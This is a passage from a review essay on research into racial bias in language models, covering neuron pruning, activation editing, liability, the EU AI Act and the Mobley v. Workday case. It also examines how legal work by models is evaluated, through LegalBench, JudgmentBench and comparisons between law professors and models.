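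The neurons also differed between subjects. When Ma and colleagues identified neurons with a prompt on another subject, only 12 to 16 percent of them also appeared in the set for a given purchase prompt. The overlap was highest for services, where the user also asks about a price, and lowest for activities. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in forms specific to each context, and that no single "bias neuron" accounts for all of it.

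Lighter pruning may also partly explain the weak result across subjects. Prompts on different subjects have fewer neurons in common, so the hardest test also changed the model least. Ma and colleagues could have checked this explanation by pruning the same number of neurons in each test, but they report no such comparison.

The middle test also complicates their account. A third of the gap remained even when the neurons came from nine other purchases, where little changed except the product. If a repair becomes less effective when the product changes from a bicycle to a piano, a shop with thousands of products can't easily repair its model either.

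### Editing out race itself

A model could represent a person's race the same way in every context but use it differently, lowering a price in one and raising a basketball ranking in another. Removing the information about race would then fix both problems without having to find each bias separately. Pruning neurons is a crude way to attempt this, because a concept can be spread across many neurons that also have other functions.

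Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried a more precise method on four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They treated the activations in each layer as a list of numbers, v, and compared the average list for white-associated inputs with the average for Black-associated inputs. The difference, after rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. They then edited the activations as the model ran:

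v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the position of v along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 4 and the other averages 2, the edit moves every applicant to 3 and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

Karvonen and Marks found these directions using short artificial scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' earlier audit, then tested them on real résumés. The résumé prompts included realistic details that lead models to favour Black and female candidates, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. With these details, the racial gap in interview rates in Mistral Small, for example, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, even though the prompts told the model not to discriminate.

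When the companies and instructions changed, the edit still usually reduced the gap to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no names and signalled race only through a college, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college, or Emory. After the edit, scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

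This is the best evidence against the idea that every context needs its own fix. However, Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on yes-or-no hiring decisions, and the scenarios they used to derive it covered several kinds of decision. Nobody has reported whether the same edit would close the gap in suggested bicycle prices.

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in a similar study of two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, titled *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They searched for a part of the activations where an edit would change the decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name, and then replaced its contents with the average across races. In Gemma, this cut racial bias by 58 percent in college admissions and by 38 percent in hiring.

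Removing the part that Nguyen and Tan found with admissions prompts also cut bias in hiring by 63 percent. But removing a random part of the same size cut it by 46 percent, so the result is weaker evidence of a general representation than the first figure suggests. When they rewrote the admissions prompt as a bulleted list, editing the model this way made Gemma reject almost everyone. In Llama, the edit didn't carry over to new settings at all.

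These differences could come from the size of the models, the editing method or the variety of the training examples, and no study has varied them one at a time. A better pruning method might also reduce bias more than Ma and colleagues' version did. *Attention Pruning* (2025) describes a search for combinations of attention heads to remove, which reduced gender bias more effectively than earlier pruning methods.

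Ma and colleagues studied only race, but some parts of a model may affect bias on several traits. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) found that some attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each contributed to several social biases.

### Who should be responsible for the bias?

Ma and colleagues conclude from their results that if bias depends on context, deployers are in the best position to reduce it, because they know the task and often hold the private data needed to test for bias. They argue that holding deployers legally liable may be a necessary part of any solution, and that liability would be less effective if placed on the developer of a general model, unless the developer can get such data from deployers.

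In the Stanford Law School announcement *Bias in Large Language Models—and Who Should Be Held Accountable*, Nyarko still says there are "good reasons" to hold developers accountable for some of the harm their models cause. The announcement lists hiring among the contexts tested, but the study has no hiring scenario.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment on one small model. Many deployers also can't act on it, because they can't see inside the model they use. A company that uses an OpenAI model over the internet, for example, can't prune the model's neurons. It can change the prompt, but that is unreliable. Karvonen and Marks found cases where it failed, and Nguyen and Tan report that Gemma's racial bias in hiring more than doubled when they told it not to discriminate.

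Deployers can still test a model on their own task, choose a different model or leave the decision to a person. Liability would give them a reason to do so and to demand better models from developers. The case for making deployers test a model is therefore stronger than the case for making them repair it, since repair often requires the developer's help.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose such a division. They agree that fairness depends on context and that researchers don't yet know how training choices affect fairness in later uses, so they would not require developers to guarantee a particular outcome. They want companies that supply general models to disclose whom they supply and to study how their design choices affect fairness, or at least to release enough information for outside researchers to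 do so. Deployers would disclose information about their users and how they personalize the system, and evaluate its effects in practice.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also divides the duties. It classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. An employer that uses such software must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell applicants about it. The provider, which builds the software, has heavier duties, including checking its training data for bias. Ma and colleagues reasonably cite the Act in support of focusing on specific uses, but it places much of the burden on the provider rather than the employer. Raman and colleagues explain that a deployer that substantially modifies a general model may take on a provider's duties too.

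The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit is testing how far liability extends beyond the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Karvonen and Marks showed that language models can infer race from a candidate's college, although the models they tested favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

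Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court let that claim proceed, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, although Ma and colleagues write that it "agreed" with the plaintiffs. Judge Rita Lin rejected the intentional discrimination claim and allowed the disparate impact claim. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, but no court has found that the software discriminates.

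In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of a nationwide class. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each employer turns on and configures the AI features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that applicants reported the same results whether they applied to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features or to nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

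The case can't settle whether the developer of a general language model is liable, because Workday is the only defendant. But it shows why Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose their evaluations. Workday has bias-testing data that the plaintiffs can't see, because a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects it, Law360 reported on June 1, 2026.

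## How well do language models do legal work, and who can judge it?

To find out whether a model does legal work well, someone has to decide what a good answer is, whereas an audit for bias only has to compare the model's answers with one another. Deciding this is easy when a question has one right answer, and Nyarko's first large project on the subject used only such questions.

### LegalBench

Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published *LegalBench*, a set of 44 tasks for testing legal reasoning, and invited lawyers and computer scientists to add more. By August 2023, 40 contributors had assembled 162 tasks, which Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) describe in the full *LegalBench* paper.

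The tasks cover six types of legal reasoning: spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule, applying it to facts, reaching the right conclusion, interpreting a text and understanding how an argument works. In one task, the model receives a prompt stating that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. The model must then identify which law applies to a contract, such as Alice's agreement to sell Bob her bike for $50. The Code applies to that agreement because a bike is a good.

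The 2023 study compared 20 models. Two models from around that time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, score 64 and 80 percent on Vals AI's current leaderboard, *LegalBench* (2026). As of October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard with 88.6 percent, and the top 30 models were within four points of one another. LegalBench can still identify weak models, but it is little help in choosing among the best.

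Guha and colleagues included only questions with objectively correct answers, and 112 of the 162 tasks have only two answer options. They acknowledge that the collection can't test work on which reasonable lawyers disagree. Scores on open-ended work depend heavily on how it is graded. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scores 91 percent with partial credit, but 55 percent when an answer must pass every check.

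### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Rubric scoring means grading one answer at a time against set criteria. The alternative, pairwise preference, means showing a judge two answers and asking which is better overall. In his interview with Stanford Law School, Nyarko compares this to asking which of two paintings is more creative. Most people could answer, even if they couldn't list what makes a painting creative.

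*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has Nyarko among its nine authors, tested which method better detects differences in quality. The researchers needed documents whose order of quality they already knew, so they created their own. They took 30 tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour or planning questions for potential jurors, from a private collection owned by the legal technology company Harvey. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance they requested.

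The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three against Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

Yang and colleagues then ranked the three levels for each task, once by average rubric score and once by the lawyers' preferences. They compared each ranking with the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation, which for three items is

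ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 4

where each d is the number of places by which a level is out of position. A perfect ranking scores 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and the reverse order gives −1. Random rankings average 0.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation, 30 tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

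The correlations pool many judgments, which makes the difference look larger than it is for any single lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for each task. If each lawyer is right 67 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93 percent of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less because, in about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, documents from two different levels got the same number of points.

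### Are the quality levels a fair yardstick?

The three levels also differed in length, with excellent documents typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3 percent of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They had Claude write a new version of each lower-level document that was longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The excellent documents' win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred them, fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. If being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, then

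effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

effect of everything else = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

On this assumption, about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage came with their length. If lengths were equal, they would win 57 percent of comparisons, slightly above the 54.2 percent for rubrics. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

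A longer memo may deserve to win because it covers more exceptions, so the effect of length isn't all bias. Lawyers with 20 years or more in practice also preferred the higher level less often than those with up to seven years (56 percent of the time versus about 74 percent). Either the most senior lawyers judged less well, or the levels don't match what they value. The levels are a fair test of whether lawyers notice what Claude changes when a prompt asks for better work, but a weaker test of whether they recognize good legal work.

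Two of the authors work for companies with an interest in the subject. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics, and Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited 40 of the lawyers. The result reflects poorly on Harvey's rubrics, but it could benefit a company that supplies expert judgments. The data are public, so others can check the analysis. Yang and colleagues still see a use for rubrics, which can show why a document fell short.

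### Professors against models

Yang and colleagues published JudgmentBench on May 24, 2026. Three days later, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues published *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, which used pairwise preference to compare models with people. They recruited 16 contracts professors who all teach from the same casebook, from 14 US law schools.

The professors wrote questions that first-year students might ask after class. The researchers chose 40 questions, ten in each of four categories: cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical facts, and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. The student wants to know whether the winner can still claim the prize.

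Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM largely runs on the same model as Gemini 2.5 Pro but could look up passages in the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 comparisons.

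The two models had an average win rate of 75.33 percent against the professors, and did about as well on hypotheticals and policy questions as on recall questions. Every judge preferred the models in at least 56 percent of comparisons. Individual professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3 to 51 percent.

Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. They flagged 3.53 percent of the models' answers and 12.06 percent of the professors'. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1 to almost 40 percent, and at least one professor had a lower rate than either model, so how a chatbot compares with a student's own professor depends a great deal on the professor.

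The 16 judges also appear to be co-authors, since the paper lists 16 authors at 14 law schools outside Stanford. Blind judging limits the risk that this affected the result. The judges are also a small group, and 38 percent of them worked at one of the 14 top-ranked law schools, compared with 22 percent of all 60 professors who had recently taught from the casebook.

Salinas and colleagues also tested whether the judges shared a professional standard or just a preference for the models' answers. When two judges saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor, they agreed about 77 percent of the time on policy questions and 65 to 68 percent on other questions. Agreement was usually well above the theoretical minimum, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose Gemini.

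That comparison proves little, because agreement can never fall below this minimum. Suppose three of five judges choose Gemini. Four of the ten possible pairs of judges then agree, which is 40 percent, while the formula gives 20 percent. A better benchmark is two judges who each choose Gemini at random 76 percent of the time, its actual win rate. They would agree with a probability of

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

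Agreement was well above this level on policy questions but only slightly above it on the others. Judges were more likely to choose a professor's answer over a model's if the other judges rated that professor highly, which is better evidence that they shared a standard.

### Speed, length and correctness

The professors had instructions to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. Salinas and colleagues reply that professors answer questions under similar conditions in office hours. They also removed the 14 of 153 answers for which a professor had reported not teaching the topic or having to look something up, and the result barely changed. That check addresses unfamiliar topics but not the time limit. The study shows that models can beat a professor's quick answers, but it did not compare them with answers that professors had more time to consider.

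Longer answers also won more often. The researchers had told the models to aim for about 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers from the first round, but the models competed against the professors' timed answers from the second. To check whether style explained the models' wins, the researchers tried to predict the judges' choices from seven surface features, including length, readability and confident tone. Only length made an answer significantly more likely to win, and the models still won more often than these features predicted. Nyarko's impression is that the models covered more exceptions and edge cases, while the professors answered more directly.

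Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain a win rate of 75 percent. But adjusting for length statistically is a weaker test than reversing the lengths in an experiment, and in JudgmentBench reversing them changed the lawyers' preferences considerably.

Judges may also prefer a wrong answer. Salinas and colleagues argue that much of law has no single right answer, and that expert preferences capture qualities an answer key would miss. But the professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, so the researchers could have checked those for accuracy. The low rate of harmful flags is only partly reassuring, because a comparison took about 45 seconds in trial runs, and a judge working at that speed could overlook a plausible mistake.

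Wally Boston, an education writer, argues in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* that some of the best teaching departs from the consensus, so a model that reliably matches the profession's shared standard may make legal education more uniform. Counting experts' votes can't reveal the loss of such teaching, because unusual answers tend to get fewer votes.

### Using a model as the judge

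The professors had no time to judge every new model, so Salinas and colleagues tested a language model as a substitute. They had Meta's Llama-4 Maverick judge 754 pairs of answers that professors had already judged. It agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the professor whose choices were closest to everyone else's. They then had it decide 42,652 comparisons among a larger set of systems.

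Every system ranked above the professors' average. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ChatGPT 5.4 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI reports the opposite order for the two Gemini models on LegalBench, where 3.1 Pro scores 87.4 percent and 2.5 Pro scores 84.3. Salinas and colleagues suspect that Google stopped tuning its models for teaching after version 2.5. NotebookLM and a commercial tutor, which both run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and draw on the casebook, ranked well below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The researchers suggest that long passages from the book may have distracted them.

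In the interview, Nyarko says the gap between models and humans grows as models improve. The top two places in the ranking fit that description better than the ranking as a whole does.

Language models used as judges are known to favor long answers and the output of related models. Meta, which developed Maverick, made none of the ranked systems, which reduces the second problem. But the researchers checked Maverick's judgments only on answers by professors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, not on those of newer models. Maverick also scored 77.8 percent on LegalBench, lower than every model it ranked for which Vals AI lists a score, so it may miss legal mistakes in those models' answers.

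In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had eight models judge the same kinds of documents. All eight recovered the intended order better through preferences than through rubrics, but their accuracy varied widely. GPT-5.4 chose the higher level 60 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 89 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the lawyers. A model can follow the intended order more closely than lawyers do and still predict lawyers' preferences poorly.

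### A worse result in patent law

Lisa Ouellette, Nyarko's colleague at Stanford, and three other law professors had reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2025. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and NotebookLM the text of a patent law casebook and asked 185 questions, some from their own students. According to TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, they judged 26 percent of GPT-4o's answers, 14 percent of Claude's and 31 percent of NotebookLM's to be harmful for learning. Another 25 to 32 percent were incomplete or contained minor errors. None of the four professors would recommend the tools to students.

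Brian Leiter, a law professor, pointed out in *Can AI hold office hours?* (2025), on his philosophy blog Leiter Reports, that the answers were incomplete or wrong half the time. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Embed ChatGPT Into College Students' Lives* (2025) quotes Jonathan Masur, one of Ouellette's co-authors, calling such tools "a good way to lead students astray". Both comments came a year before the contracts study appeared.

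The models' age probably explains part of the difference. Salinas and colleagues say that theirs was the first study of this kind to test models that reason before they answer. The method also matters, because Ouellette's team graded each answer separately and did not grade any professors' answers for comparison. In the contracts study, judges flagged 12 percent of professors' answers as harmful, so Claude's 14 percent in patent law might not look so bad next to a human score. However, the two studies used different graders and standards.

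Both studies tested NotebookLM, which gave harmful answers 31 percent of the time in patent law and less than 4 percent of the time in contracts. Its underlying model, the subject and the graders all differed between the studies, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Nyarko is cautiously optimistic that the contracts result extends to other fields, but he says the patent study shows a need for more research.

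### What Nyarko would leave to a model

In the fall of 2024, Nyarko gave his contracts students an AI tutor. He and his team had to monitor every conversation and correct the tutor's mistakes, which were fairly common. He now sees little risk in letting students ask a model short questions about contract law, but he would not want them to use one for his optional homework, because struggling with a problem can be part of learning. He cites an experiment in which students who had AI for one problem gave up sooner on the next, when they had to work without it.

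The contracts study did not measure learning, and Nyarko would like to compare classes with and without an AI tutor. He says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that he is not advocating "wholesale adoption of AI tutors". Some schools are cautious too. UC Berkeley's law school, for example, restricted AI in assignments and exams in 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

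Nyarko is more enthusiastic about simulations. A negotiation class might hold four to six practice negotiations in a term, because each one needs two sides with matching schedules. With a model on the other side, students could do two a week. His lab has built a simulator for merger negotiations, which students and junior lawyers would never handle alone in real life. He says finding out whether such practice develops their judgment will take long-term studies.

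In his interview with Stanford Law School, Nyarko says people underrate AI's ability to draft long, complex contracts like those in his venture financing trial. He thinks models can draft them well with enough structure. But he thinks people without lawyers often expect too much when they give a chatbot some documents and file the result in court. The filing looks plausible to them, but a trained lawyer can see that it isn't very good.

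Nyarko expects that by 2031 it will look mistaken to give models structured tasks and reserve judgment for humans, as many lawyers would. He thinks models already have better judgment than people often give them credit for, and that some kinds of judgment can be broken into steps a model can follow. The contracts study supports him on short answers, where the models' advantage was about as large on hypotheticals and policy as on recall. JudgmentBench doesn't show whether this holds for longer work, because Claude wrote all the documents and there was no lawyer's work to compare them with. Nyarko doesn't expect lawyers to disappear, and he doubts that models will be able to copy all of their judgment.
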